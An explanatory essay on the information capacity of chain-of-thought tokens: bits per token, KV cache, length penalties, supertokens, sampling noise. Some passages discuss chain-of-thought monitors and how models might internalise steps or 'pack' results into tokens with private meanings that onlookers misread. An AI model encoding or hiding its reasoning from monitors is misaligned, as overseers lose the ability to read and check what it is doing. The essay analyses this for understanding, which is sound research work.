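# How much reasoning a single token can carry, and whether training can pack several steps into one

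## Tokens, forward passes and steps

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark, and all tokens come from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text helps the model as well as the people who read it, because any result written there is available to all later computation. Developers pay for every token, so they have a reason to make the chain of thought shorter. If the shorter text still leads to the right answers, the question is how much reasoning each remaining token carries.

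### From text to the next token

Suppose a user types "(17 + 25) × 3 =". A tokeniser, a small program that runs before the network, splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its position in the vocabulary. The network turns each position number into a vector (a long list of numbers) and applies its layers in sequence, each layer mapping the current vectors to new ones, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) sets out. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. It produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, high for "126" if the model is good at arithmetic and low for nearly everything else. The software then samples, meaning it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and appends that token to the text. The next forward pass starts from the longer text.

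*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) puts one round of this loop into two lines:

$$(h_t, o_t) = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad p(x_{t+1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(g(o_t))$$

Here $x_t$ is the newest token, $o_t$ is the last layer's output vector, $h_t$ is a memory of all positions so far, $g$ turns $o_t$ into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Only the sampled token $x_{t+1}$ and the memory $h_t$ enter the next round. The thousands of numbers in $o_t$ are therefore reduced to one choice of token, which carries at most 17 bits for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

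The memory $h_t$ is the key-value cache. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use attention to move information between positions. In every layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's current vector. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all positions so far and adds up their values, giving more weight to the better matches. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates the cache size for Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each. For each token, every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number. That comes to 327,680 bytes per token, or about 2.6 million bits.

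In one sense, the cache is not a second channel from earlier reasoning to later reasoning, although it holds far more than the 17 bits in a token. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. If someone deleted the cache and ran the same tokens through the network again, the same keys and values would come back, so the cache saves computation without adding information to the text.

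At layer 40, a forward pass can use the cache to read what the first 39 layers worked out at an earlier position, even if no token names the result. But it cannot use the cache to feed a result from layer 79 of an earlier pass into its own first layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) stresses that information gets from later layers back to earlier ones only through the chain of thought, and this limits how long a chain of dependent operations can run without a written token.

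Levy and colleagues compare a language model generating text to a person in a room with a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results, but might also do several sums in their head before writing anything, or use private abbreviations that an onlooker would misread. The way a language model generates text allows both habits.

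### Bits, entropy and mutual information

The unit for measuring what a token holds comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as the toss of a fair coin. Eight equally likely possibilities make three bits, because three yes-or-no choices pick out one of eight. When the possibilities are not equally likely, the measure is the entropy, the average uncertainty about the outcome before anyone sees it:

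$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A loaded coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Someone who always guesses heads is usually right, so they learn less from seeing the result than they would with a fair coin. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

Entropy on its own cannot show how much a token conveys about the reasoning, because noise has entropy too. If a model gave equal probability to two tokens for no reason connected with the problem, the draw between them would have one bit of entropy and would be worthless to later computation. The quantity that leaves noise out is mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

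$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. In Shannon's example, a channel transmits fair binary digits and gets one in a hundred wrong. Each received digit carries 0.919 bits, rather than 0.99, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If the channel gets half the digits wrong, the received stream still matches the original half the time by chance, but it carries no information about it.

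For a language model, $X$ is an intermediate result that the model has computed and $Y$ is the token it samples. Their mutual information is the information the token carries about the result. This measure is only useful over a population of problems, so a figure in bits means little without saying which problems it averages over. The sum of 17 and 25 is always 42, so for that single problem the intermediate result has zero entropy and no token can carry any information about it. If both numbers are drawn at random from 10 to 99, their sum has an entropy of about 7.2 bits, and a token that always gives the correct sum carries all 7.2 bits.

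### Information is not the same as computation

Shannon notes that a machine that prints the digits of π has an entropy of zero, because its output contains no element of chance. All the work is in computing the digits. They don't need to be sent over a channel, because the receiver could build a second machine to compute them, though Shannon concedes that this may be impractical.

In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett calls this second quantity logical depth and defines it as the plausible number of computational steps in an object's causal history. A random string has about as much information as its length allows, but it is shallow because a program that contains the string can print it at once. A long row of zeros is also shallow, though it has almost no information. The second million digits of π look random but come from a short program that takes a long time to run. They may well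 be deep, though Bennett notes that this is unproven. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes an earlier passage of his about a table of planetary positions. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting conditions, but it saves its owner from calculating the positions.

A chain of thought for an arithmetic problem is much like that table. The question already determines every intermediate result, so writing the results down adds no information, but it saves later passes from working them out again. The number of bits in a token therefore doesn't limit the number of steps needed to produce it. A model that writes "odd" at the end of a thousand-step calculation has produced at most one bit, which is no more than it would produce by simulating a coin toss and writing "heads" with no reasoning.

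Bennett counts all the steps of a computation. A neural network does many operations in parallel, so it is more useful to count only the steps that have to wait for one another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this with circuit depth, the length of the longest path from input to output when the whole computation is made up of simple operations. Here, a step is one operation whose result a later operation needs, and serial depth is the length of the longest chain of such operations. In (17 + 25) × 3, the multiplication needs the sum, so the serial depth is two. In (17 + 25) × (8 − 5), there are three operations, but the serial depth is still two because the subtraction can run alongside the addition.

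Assuming each number is a single token, two models could answer the first sum in different ways. One writes "17 + 25 = 42, 42 × 3 = 126", and the other writes "126" straight away. Both end with the same token, and the arithmetic has a serial depth of two in both cases. But the first model wrote 42 down and started again from it, whereas the second had to do both steps without writing anything in between. The second model may not have computed 42 at all. It may have multiplied first and then added 51 to 75, which also has a serial depth of two.

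### Why developers shorten reasoning

Every new token takes a full forward pass, and every pass has to fetch the model's weights and the entire cache from memory. Singh shows that at long context the time goes into moving this data rather than into arithmetic. For Llama-3-70B the weights take up 140 gigabytes, and the cache of a single text of 128,000 tokens adds another 42. Reasoning lengthens individual requests from about a thousand tokens towards a hundred thousand or a million, so each new token requires moving more data as the reasoning goes on. The model also generates the tokens one after another, and the user waits for all of them. Some of this length is unnecessary. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning models that "overthink", writing long chains that use more compute without making the answers more accurate.

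The usual remedy is a length penalty. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. A length penalty lowers the reward as the text gets longer. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) uses a simple version that gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.005 for every token. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) describes how the developers of Kimi k1.5 penalised the longer responses among several to the same input, and how the ThinkPrune method cut responses off at a maximum length that was lowered in stages. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, also lists penalties that adjust to the model's current accuracy and rewards for hitting a target length given in the prompt.

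A penalty of this kind can make a model worse even when training works exactly as specified. *Selective Latent Thinking* reports that after 50 training steps, Llama-3.2-1B's average response on the GSM8K school maths problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%. On those figures, the average reward rose from about 0.15 to about 0.21 (leaving out a term that holds the model close to its starting point). At 0.005 per token, dropping two tokens raises the reward as much as gaining one percentage point of accuracy, and the model dropped 49 tokens for a loss of 18 points. This is one small model with one setting of the penalty, and other cases turned out better. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports that a penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model improved both performance and efficiency on a yes-or-no task about stories.

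Korbak and colleagues describe monitors, automated systems that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs that it intends to misbehave. They argue for monitoring largely because a model has to write down some of its reasoning on hard enough tasks, and by default people can understand what it writes. They also warn that a length penalty might lead a model to shortcut important reasoning steps. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* predicts more bluntly that, because generating tokens takes time and money, training will reinforce shorter paths and move more of the work into the unwritten computation before each token. Neither the warning nor the prediction is an experimental result. A shorter text need not mean that any work has moved, and whether a monitor loses anything depends on what was left out.

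### Trimming, internalising and packing

A model might answer the sum at length by writing, "First I add 17 and 25, which gives 42. Then I multiply 42 by 3, which gives 126." There are three quite different ways to shorten this answer.

| | What the model writes | Where the middle result is |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming | 17 + 25 = 42, 42 × 3 = 126 | In a token of its own |
| Internalising | 126 | In no token |
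| Packing | One token that stands for the pair 42 and 126 | In the same token as the product |

Trimming removes words that don't state an intermediate result. Even if the text were trimmed to "42, 126", the model would still write down the result of each step before using it. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports what looks like trimming. Its method estimates how much each step of the text raises the probability of the correct answer and puts most of the penalty on the steps that raise it least. Reasoning length fell by 64.3% on average, while accuracy improved by 5.7%. Trimming is the natural explanation, but these two figures can't rule out that the model also began to do some of the easier steps without writing them down.

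A model internalises a step when it does the step inside the forward pass and writes no token for it, so a monitor sees a correct answer but no working. For example, suppose a model adds 17 and 25 this way as part of a longer calculation. If it is later asked for that sum, it has to add the numbers again or find the 42 among the cached keys and values in a layer where it can still use it.

In packing, the model writes the results of several steps into one token, or into fewer tokens than before, so that later computation can read them all. An ordinary vocabulary has no token for "42 and 126". The model would have to give that meaning to an existing token, such as "harbour", and then write and read it consistently. Packing is therefore stranger to learn than the other two, which only require the model to leave something out.

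Someone who sees 126 and knows the question can divide by 3 to get 42, so "126" already holds all the information about the middle result. Counting bits therefore cannot separate internalising from packing in this example. It could if the second step were to decide whether 17 + 25 is more than 40, because the answer "yes" would not reveal the sum. A token is packed if later passes read several results directly from it, without redoing or undoing the arithmetic.

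Packed text is not necessarily unreadable, and unreadable text is not necessarily packed. Levy and colleagues imagine a function that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), each of which depends on all the earlier ones. In one variant, the function computes two numbers per call but writes down only the second, so later calls have to recompute the missing ones. This is internalising, and every written number still means what it appears to mean. In another variant, the function adds ten to everything it writes and subtracts ten from everything it reads, so it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. An onlooker would misread every entry, but the text is no shorter and each entry still holds exactly one result.

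## Calculating the most a token can carry

How far a model could take packing depends first on how many different tokens it can emit. With only two tokens, it could answer one yes-or-no question per token. With four, it could answer two, because the tokens can stand for yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. In general, V tokens can tell V cases apart, which is log2 V bits. The same limit follows from mutual information, which has the same value whichever of its two quantities comes first:

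$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) \le H(Y) \le \log_2 V$$

Here X is the intermediate result and Y is the token. H(Y | X) is the sampling noise, the randomness left in the token once the result is fixed, and it can't be negative. The entropy H(Y) is largest when the model uses every token equally often. A token therefore reaches the ceiling only if the result fully determines it and all V tokens are equally common across the population of problems.

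*Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (Yu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as 50,257 tokens. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (Mittal, Gubrani and Kakollu, 2026) lists 32,000 for Meta's Llama-2, more than 100,000 for GPT-4 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma-2.

| Vocabulary size V | Most bits per token (log2 V) | Model of about this size |
|---|---|---|
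| 32,000 | 15.0 | Llama-2 |
| 50,257 | 15.6 | GPT-2 |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | GPT-4 |
| 200,000 | 17.6 | |
| 256,000 | 18.0 | Gemma-2 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | |

Each doubling of the vocabulary adds one bit to the most a token can carry, whether the vocabulary grows from 50,000 to 100,000 or from 500,000 to a million. Doubling the number of bits requires squaring the vocabulary size. Two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10 billion combinations, so replacing any such pair with a single token would require a vocabulary of 10 billion.

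The bound for a whole chain of thought follows in the same way. There are V^L different chains of L tokens, so a chain carries at most L log2 V bits. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, write this as

$$I(Y;C \mid X) \le L \log_2 V$$

where X is a programming task, C is the chain of thought and, in their notation, Y is the correct program. The left side counts what the chain reveals about the program beyond what the task already reveals. For a sum such as (17 + 25) × 3 it would be zero, because the question settles the answer. The right side holds either way.

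Jin and colleagues compared short chains that followed a plan or template, at roughly 200 to 700 tokens, with free-form chains of roughly 2,000 to 7,000 tokens. At 16.6 bits per token, the short chains can carry at most about 3,300 to 11,600 bits, and the long ones 33,000 to 116,000. The short chains achieved 85 to 95% of the accuracy of the long ones with about a tenth of the tokens, and therefore about a tenth of the capacity. Different models wrote the two kinds, so length was not the only difference between them.

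### What fits in 16.6 bits

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model could give every number from 00000 to 99999 its own token. Or a token could hold two independent values with about 316 possibilities each, three with about 46 each, or sixteen yes-or-no answers. It couldn't hold an arbitrary pair of three-digit numbers, since there are a million such pairs. A ten-digit number takes at least two tokens. A record of which squares on a chessboard are occupied takes 64 bits, or at least four tokens.

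Values that depend on each other take fewer bits to encode together than independent values. The sum of two random two-digit numbers has 7.2 bits of entropy, and including three times that sum adds none, because the sum determines it. Two independent sums have 14.4 bits and would fit in one token, but three have 21.6 bits and would not.

How much a token has to carry also depends on which problems come up. If a task only ever uses 300 of the million pairs of three-digit numbers, one token can easily stand for any of them, provided the model has a code for them.

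### Comparing a token with a hidden state

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of how AI development might unfold, argues that 16.6 bits, about the size of one 16-bit floating-point number, is a severe restriction. The residual stream, the vector that each layer passes to the next, contains thousands of such numbers. If a model fed this vector back into its early layers instead of going through a token, it could potentially pass on "over 1,000 times more information". For example, a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,900 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000.

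Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025) draw a similar contrast in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*. A sampled token carries at most log2 V bits, but they say a token's vector can store a number of bits proportional to its number of dimensions. In their method, CoT2, the model feeds back an average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of having to pick one token during its reasoning. This lets it keep several lines of reasoning going at once.

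Both contrasts compare maximum sizes. A vector carries close to its full storage size only if later layers can distinguish all of its possible settings and the model has a use for them. In one task, Gozeten and colleagues had models put a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list so that the total was as small as possible without being negative. With four numbers there are sixteen ways to choose the signs, and a blended vector can represent many partial sums together. They trained very small networks, with vectors of 16 to 32 numbers, and found that the best number of paths to blend depended on the vector's length. The practical limit was well below one path per bit of storage.

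*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay on whether developers will switch to models that reason in vectors, counters that tokens may sort the possible vectors into the categories that matter, in which case the discarded detail was unnecessary. This seems right for "42", since a later multiplication needs only the number. It is less convincing for a half-finished comparison of several strategies, because one token can't record how promising each of them looked.

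### The key-value cache as another channel

Later passes can read the key-value cache as well as the token. *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (Arike, 2025) reviews several designs that reason in vectors. In a comment there, nostalgebraist objects to comparing such a design's hidden state with an ordinary model's tokens, because the comparison leaves out the cache. The commenter writes that the model can "write out a haystack and then find the needle in it". A hidden state has a fixed size, so it may run out of room on a task that produces many intermediate results, while the cache grows with every token. The commenter calls this argument hand-wavy and wants a more precise version.

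The bound of L log2 V bits still applies to anything the question doesn't already determine, because the cache is a function of the text, as Levy and colleagues pointed out. This holds even though Llama-3-70B's cache stores 2.6 million bits per token, roughly 150,000 times the 17 bits in the token itself.

Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 100 and keep it secret. The forward pass is deterministic, and randomness enters only through sampling. If the model writes no token that depends on the number, then any number held in the cache is determined by the text so far and would be the same every time the model processed that text. A choice that the text doesn't already determine, whether between numbers or between ways to attack a problem, has to show up in the tokens.

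Results that follow from the question are different, because a later pass can read them from the cache at a higher layer without any token having carried them. Dividing the number of bits in a problem's intermediate results by 16.6 therefore doesn't give the minimum length of a chain of thought, since some of those results may never need to go through a token.

The cache still can't carry a result back to the first layer, and *AI 2027* presents its 16.6 bits as a limit on this route only. If layer 50 works out a ten-digit number, which is 33.2 bits, the next token can carry only half of it. The following pass can fetch the number from the cache at layer 51, without recalculating it, and write the other half. The whole number is then available to the first layer, after two tokens. A pass can therefore produce more than 16.6 bits of useful results, but making all of them available to the first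 layer takes several tokens.

### Merging frequent phrases into supertokens

The most a token can carry depends on the vocabulary, so one way to make tokens denser is to add new ones. Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) did this for reasoning text in *Shorthand for Thought*. They noticed that models repeatedly write phrases such as "Let's check" or "Wait, hold on", which organise the reasoning but contain little information about the problem. They turned each phrase into a single token, which they call a supertoken.

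The researchers collected each model's own chains of thought and applied byte-pair encoding to them. This is the usual method for building a vocabulary, and it repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. Ordinary tokenisers don't let a token extend over a space, but these merges could. The researchers filtered out merges that were unlikely to be useful in general, including runs of several digits, and kept the 250 most frequent of the rest. They set each new token's initial vector to the average of its parts' vectors. They then fine-tuned each model on reasoning text that used the new tokens, changing only the new tokens' vectors, the first three layers and the last layer.

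| Model | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 10,046 | 9,379 | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11,638 | 10,910 | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 6,541 | 5,789 | 56.4% | 55.9% |

Fine-tuning with supertokens shortened the text by an average of 8.1% across the three models and five maths benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the same data without supertokens shortened it by only 0.47%, so the new tokens account for nearly all of the saving. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the averages suggest. Zhao and colleagues tested whether accuracy had stayed within two percentage points for each of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Three passed, eleven were too noisy to tell, and one showed a clear loss, with the DeepSeek model falling from 78.1% to 74.8% on MATH-500.

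A model can also learn to use supertokens without its output getting shorter. When the researchers tried a lighter form of fine-tuning, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen layers, supertokens made up about 13% of Qwen3's output on MATH-500, but the output grew from 5,488 tokens to around 6,000. With the main method, 11.4% of the DeepSeek model's tokens on OlympiadBench were supertokens, and the output length hardly changed. Each supertoken replaces at least two old tokens, so the model must have written at least 11% more text than before.

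Adding more merges made the results worse. A thousand unfiltered merges could in principle have shortened the same text by 17.7%, but early in training QwQ-32B's output became 25% longer and its average accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. The model now had two ways to write the same text, such as a space followed by a zero or a single token for both, and it split its probability between them.

Supertokens put slightly more reasoning into each token, if reasoning is measured in bits. A supertoken carries the combined information of the tokens it replaces, so using 8.1% fewer tokens raises the information per token by about 9%. But this gain comes from removing tokens that the model could largely predict, though this description fits long phrases best. In phrases of 16 or more tokens, tokens after the first had 79% lower entropy than tokens outside the merges. Their entropy was only 33% lower in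 two-token phrases and no lower in three-token phrases.

The ceiling barely rose. For the Qwen models, the vocabulary grew from 151,669 to 151,919 tokens, which raises log2 V by about 0.002 bits. The method also didn't put several results into one token, because the filter excluded most of the merges that could have done so. In the running example, the model might write "Let's check" as one token, but it would still write 42 and 126 separately. All the wording is still there once the software turns the tokens back into text. The method therefore writes the same chain of thought in fewer tokens, rather than trimming, internalising or packing it.

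A supertoken for "42, 126" would count as packing, and a reader could still understand it. But frequency-based merging is unlikely to create it, because there are 10,000 pairs of numbers from 00 to 99, and any particular pair is rare across varied problems. The phrases common enough to merge appear whatever the problem is, so they carry little information about it.

### What a very large vocabulary costs

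A developer could still add every useful combination to the vocabulary by hand. Mittal and colleagues measured how vocabulary size affects ordinary text by building tokenisers of eight sizes from 500 megabytes of English educational web pages. The average token covered 4.00 characters with a vocabulary of about 8,000 and 5.19 with 262,000. Doubling the vocabulary to 524,000 and again to a million raised the most a token can carry by two bits, but lengthened the average token by only 0.6% and then 0.3%. This may be partly because an ordinary tokeniser runs out of common words to add. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which tokens that span several words cut the number of tokens in general text by up to 33%.

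Longer tokens also didn't make the text more informative. In small models that Mittal and colleagues trained, the uncertainty about each byte of text was 1.37 bits with the smallest vocabulary and 1.36 with a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. Multiplying by the characters per token gives about 5.5 bits per token for the smallest vocabulary and 7.0 for the larger one, while the ceiling rises from 13 bits to 18. The larger vocabulary puts the same information into fewer tokens, and more of each token's ceiling goes unused.

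Each extra vocabulary entry also adds computing time. To score candidates for the next token, the model multiplies its output vector by a matrix with one row per entry, so each additional bit of capacity doubles the number of rows. On an A100 graphics processor working on one text at a time, this step took 15 microseconds per token with 8,000 entries and 761 with a million, compared with 667 for all twelve layers of the small model. Batching many texts reduces the time per text, and the step takes up a smaller share of the total time in a model with more layers. Mittal and colleagues recommend about 32,000 entries for a model that runs on a user's own device and 131,000 to 262,000 for a busy data centre.

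Training is the more serious difficulty. To reach the ceiling, a model has to use all its tokens equally often, so each one appears only once in every V tokens. In 100 million tokens of training text, each entry in a vocabulary of two million would then appear 50 times. Tokens in real text are far less evenly distributed. Yu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on that amount of text and found that 97.6% of the token vectors in a vocabulary of 32,000 received more than 100 updates, compared with 7.3% in a vocabulary of two million. Performance got worse when the vocabulary grew beyond a million entries. Commercial training runs use far more text, so rare tokens receive more updates, but they are still rare relative to the others.

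*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) shows the same trade-off in prediction quality. In a model with 450 million parameters (not counting the token vectors), a larger vocabulary reduced the average prediction error, or loss, from 2.989 to 2.888, because the model got better at predicting frequent words. For rare words, the loss rose from 9.694 to 12.762. These figures are natural logarithms, so the typical probability of the correct rare word fell from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 350,000. A model that has trouble predicting a rare token would probably also have trouble using it reliably to encode an intermediate result.

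Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by changing only the model's input. Their method, SCONE, adds input vectors for as many as a billion frequent token sequences. A second network learns to produce these vectors, so rare sequences can benefit from what it learns about common ones. With SCONE, a model with 1 billion parameters outperformed an ordinary one with 1.9 billion. The added vectors enrich the model's input, but it still chooses each new token from the original vocabulary, so the most one emitted token can carry stays the same.

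## Subtracting sampling noise

A token carries less than its ceiling whenever the draw can go wrong. Suppose a model has worked out 42 and gives the token "42" a probability of 90%. One time in ten, the software writes something else. The mutual-information formula shows what this costs. With M for the intermediate result and T for the sampled token, the carried information is

$$I(M;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid M)$$

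H(T) measures how much the token varies across all problems. H(T | M) measures how much it still varies among problems with the same intermediate result. A later pass can use only the difference between them to infer that result.

If a token always gives the correct sum of two random two-digit numbers, H(T) is 7.2 bits and H(T | M) is zero, so the token carries 7.2 bits. If the model instead ignores the sum and picks uniformly at random among 128 unrelated words, H(T) and H(T | M) are both 7 bits, so the token carries zero bits. Measuring only how varied the tokens are would barely distinguish the two cases.

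### Two codes with one error in ten

Suppose a model has to pass on one of four equally likely messages, such as the remainder after dividing a number by four. It writes the right token 90% of the time, and the errors fall evenly on the other three. All four tokens are equally common overall, so H(T) is 2 bits. The noise is

$$H(T \mid M) = -0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{3} \approx 0.14 + 0.49 = 0.63$$

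The token therefore carries about 1.37 bits. A 10% error rate removes 31% of the information because a later pass can't detect which tokens are wrong.

In a code with 65,536 equally likely symbols, or 16 bits, and the same 10% error rate, the errors are spread over 65,535 wrong tokens, which raises the noise to 2.07 bits. The token still carries about 13.9 bits, ten times as much as in the small code, and the loss is only 13%. Noise at a fixed error rate is therefore a weak argument against dense tokens.

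But 13.9 bits is an average over many tokens. For any one token, the later pass has a 90% chance of getting all 16 bits right, and otherwise it gets the wrong message. Shannon proved that a sender can approach the average rate with almost no errors, but this generally requires spreading the message over long blocks of symbols. That doesn't work when a model needs the result in the next forward pass.

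### Why the softmax entropy is the wrong number

The entropy of a model's softmax output measures sampling noise, which has to be subtracted to find how much information a token carries. It is nevertheless common to treat that entropy as the limit on carried information, as Gozeten and colleagues do when they say that sampling limits a model to log2 V bits per token, "or more specifically, the Shannon entropy of the softmax output". In the small code, whichever of the four messages the model is sending, its softmax gives one token 90% and the others 3.3% each, which is an entropy of 0.63 bits. Subtracting that from 2 bits leaves 1.37 bits of carried information. If the model becomes certain, the softmax entropy drops to zero and the token carries all 2 bits, whereas if it guesses evenly, the softmax entropy is 2 bits and the token carries nothing.

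The general case follows from the fact that a forward pass is deterministic. If X is all the text so far, X fixes M, so knowing X leaves at most as much uncertainty about the token as knowing M does:

$$H(T \mid M) \ge H(T \mid X), \qquad \text{so} \qquad I(M;T) \le H(T) - H(T \mid X)$$

H(T | X) is the average softmax entropy, so it is the minimum to subtract from H(T). The correct amount can be larger, because two problems with the same intermediate result may require different tokens, such as "42" in one and "forty-two" in the other.

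The common statement holds instead for how much information a token adds for someone who has the text so far and can run the model. Suppose a model is equally likely to try algebra or geometry. Sampling one of them creates one bit that the text did not determine, and later passes need that bit to keep to the chosen method. An even draw between "So" and "Thus" also creates one bit, but usually nothing later depends on it. The softmax entropy is the same in both cases. When the model is sure that the next token is "42", the entropy is zero because the text already determines the sum, although later passes may rely on that token more than on any other.

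### Errors over a long chain

If every token in a chain has to be right, small error rates compound quickly. Suppose errors are independent and nothing repairs them. With 90% reliability per token, a chain of twenty tokens is entirely correct 0.9^20 of the time, or about 12%. With 99% reliability, it is about 82%. A chain of 10,000 tokens would need an error rate of about one in 95,000 to be entirely correct 90% of the time.

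Packing shortens the chain, which leaves fewer chances for error. If a model sends 16 bits as eight tokens from the four-way code and gets each token right 90% of the time, all eight are right only 43% of the time. A single token from the large code, also at 90% accuracy, sends the same 16 bits correctly 90% of the time. To match it, each of the eight tokens would need to be 98.7% accurate. A dense token can therefore have up to about eight times the error rate of a sparse one before packing makes the message less reliable. In a real model the ratio may well be higher, because models predict rare tokens badly.

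### Temperature and greedy decoding

Developers control sampling noise with the temperature, a number τ that divides every token's score before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens, and higher ones give unlikely tokens more of a chance. At the limit of zero the software always takes the likeliest token, a method called greedy decoding. Applied to the two codes, which are both 90% reliable at a temperature of 1, the formula gives:

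| Temperature | Chance of the right token, 4 symbols | Chance of the right token, 65,536 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 0.7 | 97.4% | 99.96% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 9.7% |
| 2.0 | 63% | 1.2% |

The dense code is far more sensitive to temperature. Each of its 65,535 wrong tokens has a tiny probability, which a low temperature nearly eliminates, but a high temperature raises all of them at once. Real errors would probably cluster on a few near misses, which would bring the values in the two columns closer together.

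Greedy decoding removes sampling noise. Small changes in the scores don't affect the output either, as long as the same token scores highest. But greedy decoding doesn't correct arithmetic errors, so if the model wrongly scores 43 highest, it will write 43 every time. Greedy decoding is also of little use during reinforcement learning, which compares different attempts at the same problem and needs randomness to produce them. A code learned during reinforcement learning would have to work despite the noise at the training temperature.

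### Redundancy as protection

A message is redundant if it contains more symbols than it needs to convey its information. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about half redundant, and the surplus lets a reader correct mistakes. Suppose a model writes, "I add 17 and 25, which gives 47. Then I multiply 42 by 3." A later pass can detect that 47 and 42 don't match, and it can redo the sum because both inputs are in the text. If sampling had instead changed "add" to "subtract", the 42 would reveal the mistake.

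A dense code loses most of this protection. Suppose "harbour" stands for the pair 42 and 126, and "garden" for 43 and 129. If the software draws "garden" by mistake, the text contains a valid pair of results, and nothing next to it looks wrong. A later pass could recompute the pair from the question, but that repeats the work the token was supposed to save. It might also read the original result from the key-value cache, in layers above the one that computed it.

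The model could add redundancy back by writing each token from the large code three times. At least two copies would then be right 97% of the time, but the 16 bits would take three tokens, or 5.3 bits per token. The 97% figure assumes that the three draws are independent. But a model reads its first copy before it writes the second, so it may copy a mistake.

### How uncertain real reasoning tokens are

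Calculating I(M;T) for a real model takes many problems with known intermediate results and a record of which token the model wrote for each. Researchers usually measure the softmax entropy instead, because it needs only the model's probabilities. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, at a temperature of 1. Of more than a million tokens, 50.64% had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had one above 0.672. They don't give the base of the logarithm, but if it is the natural one, 0.672 is 0.97 bits, about the uncertainty of a coin toss. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy.

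This helps explain how a chain of 10,000 tokens can still work when each token is sampled. At an entropy below 0.01, the software picks something other than the most likely token less than about once in 750 draws. Where the model is less certain, several tokens often work equally well.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the uncertain tokens, which they call forking tokens, were mostly words that steer the reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". The near-certain tokens were often word endings, pieces of code or parts of mathematical expressions. The researchers also changed the temperature separately for tokens above and below the 0.672 threshold. Raising it for the forking tokens gave much better results than raising it for the others, where it could turn the output into nonsense. One would expect this if more continuations are acceptable at a forking token than elsewhere.

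Wang and colleagues then trained models by reinforcement learning, using only the most uncertain 20% of tokens to update the weights. Qwen3-32B scored 56.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 45.6% when all tokens were used, and it also wrote longer answers. For Qwen3-8B the choice made little difference. Training on only the other 80% of tokens made results clearly worse. They conclude that low-entropy tokens contribute little to reasoning performance, but the experiment tests which tokens are useful to train on. A model that already writes "42" with certainty has nothing left to learn at that position, but the "42" stayed in the text throughout, where later passes could use it.

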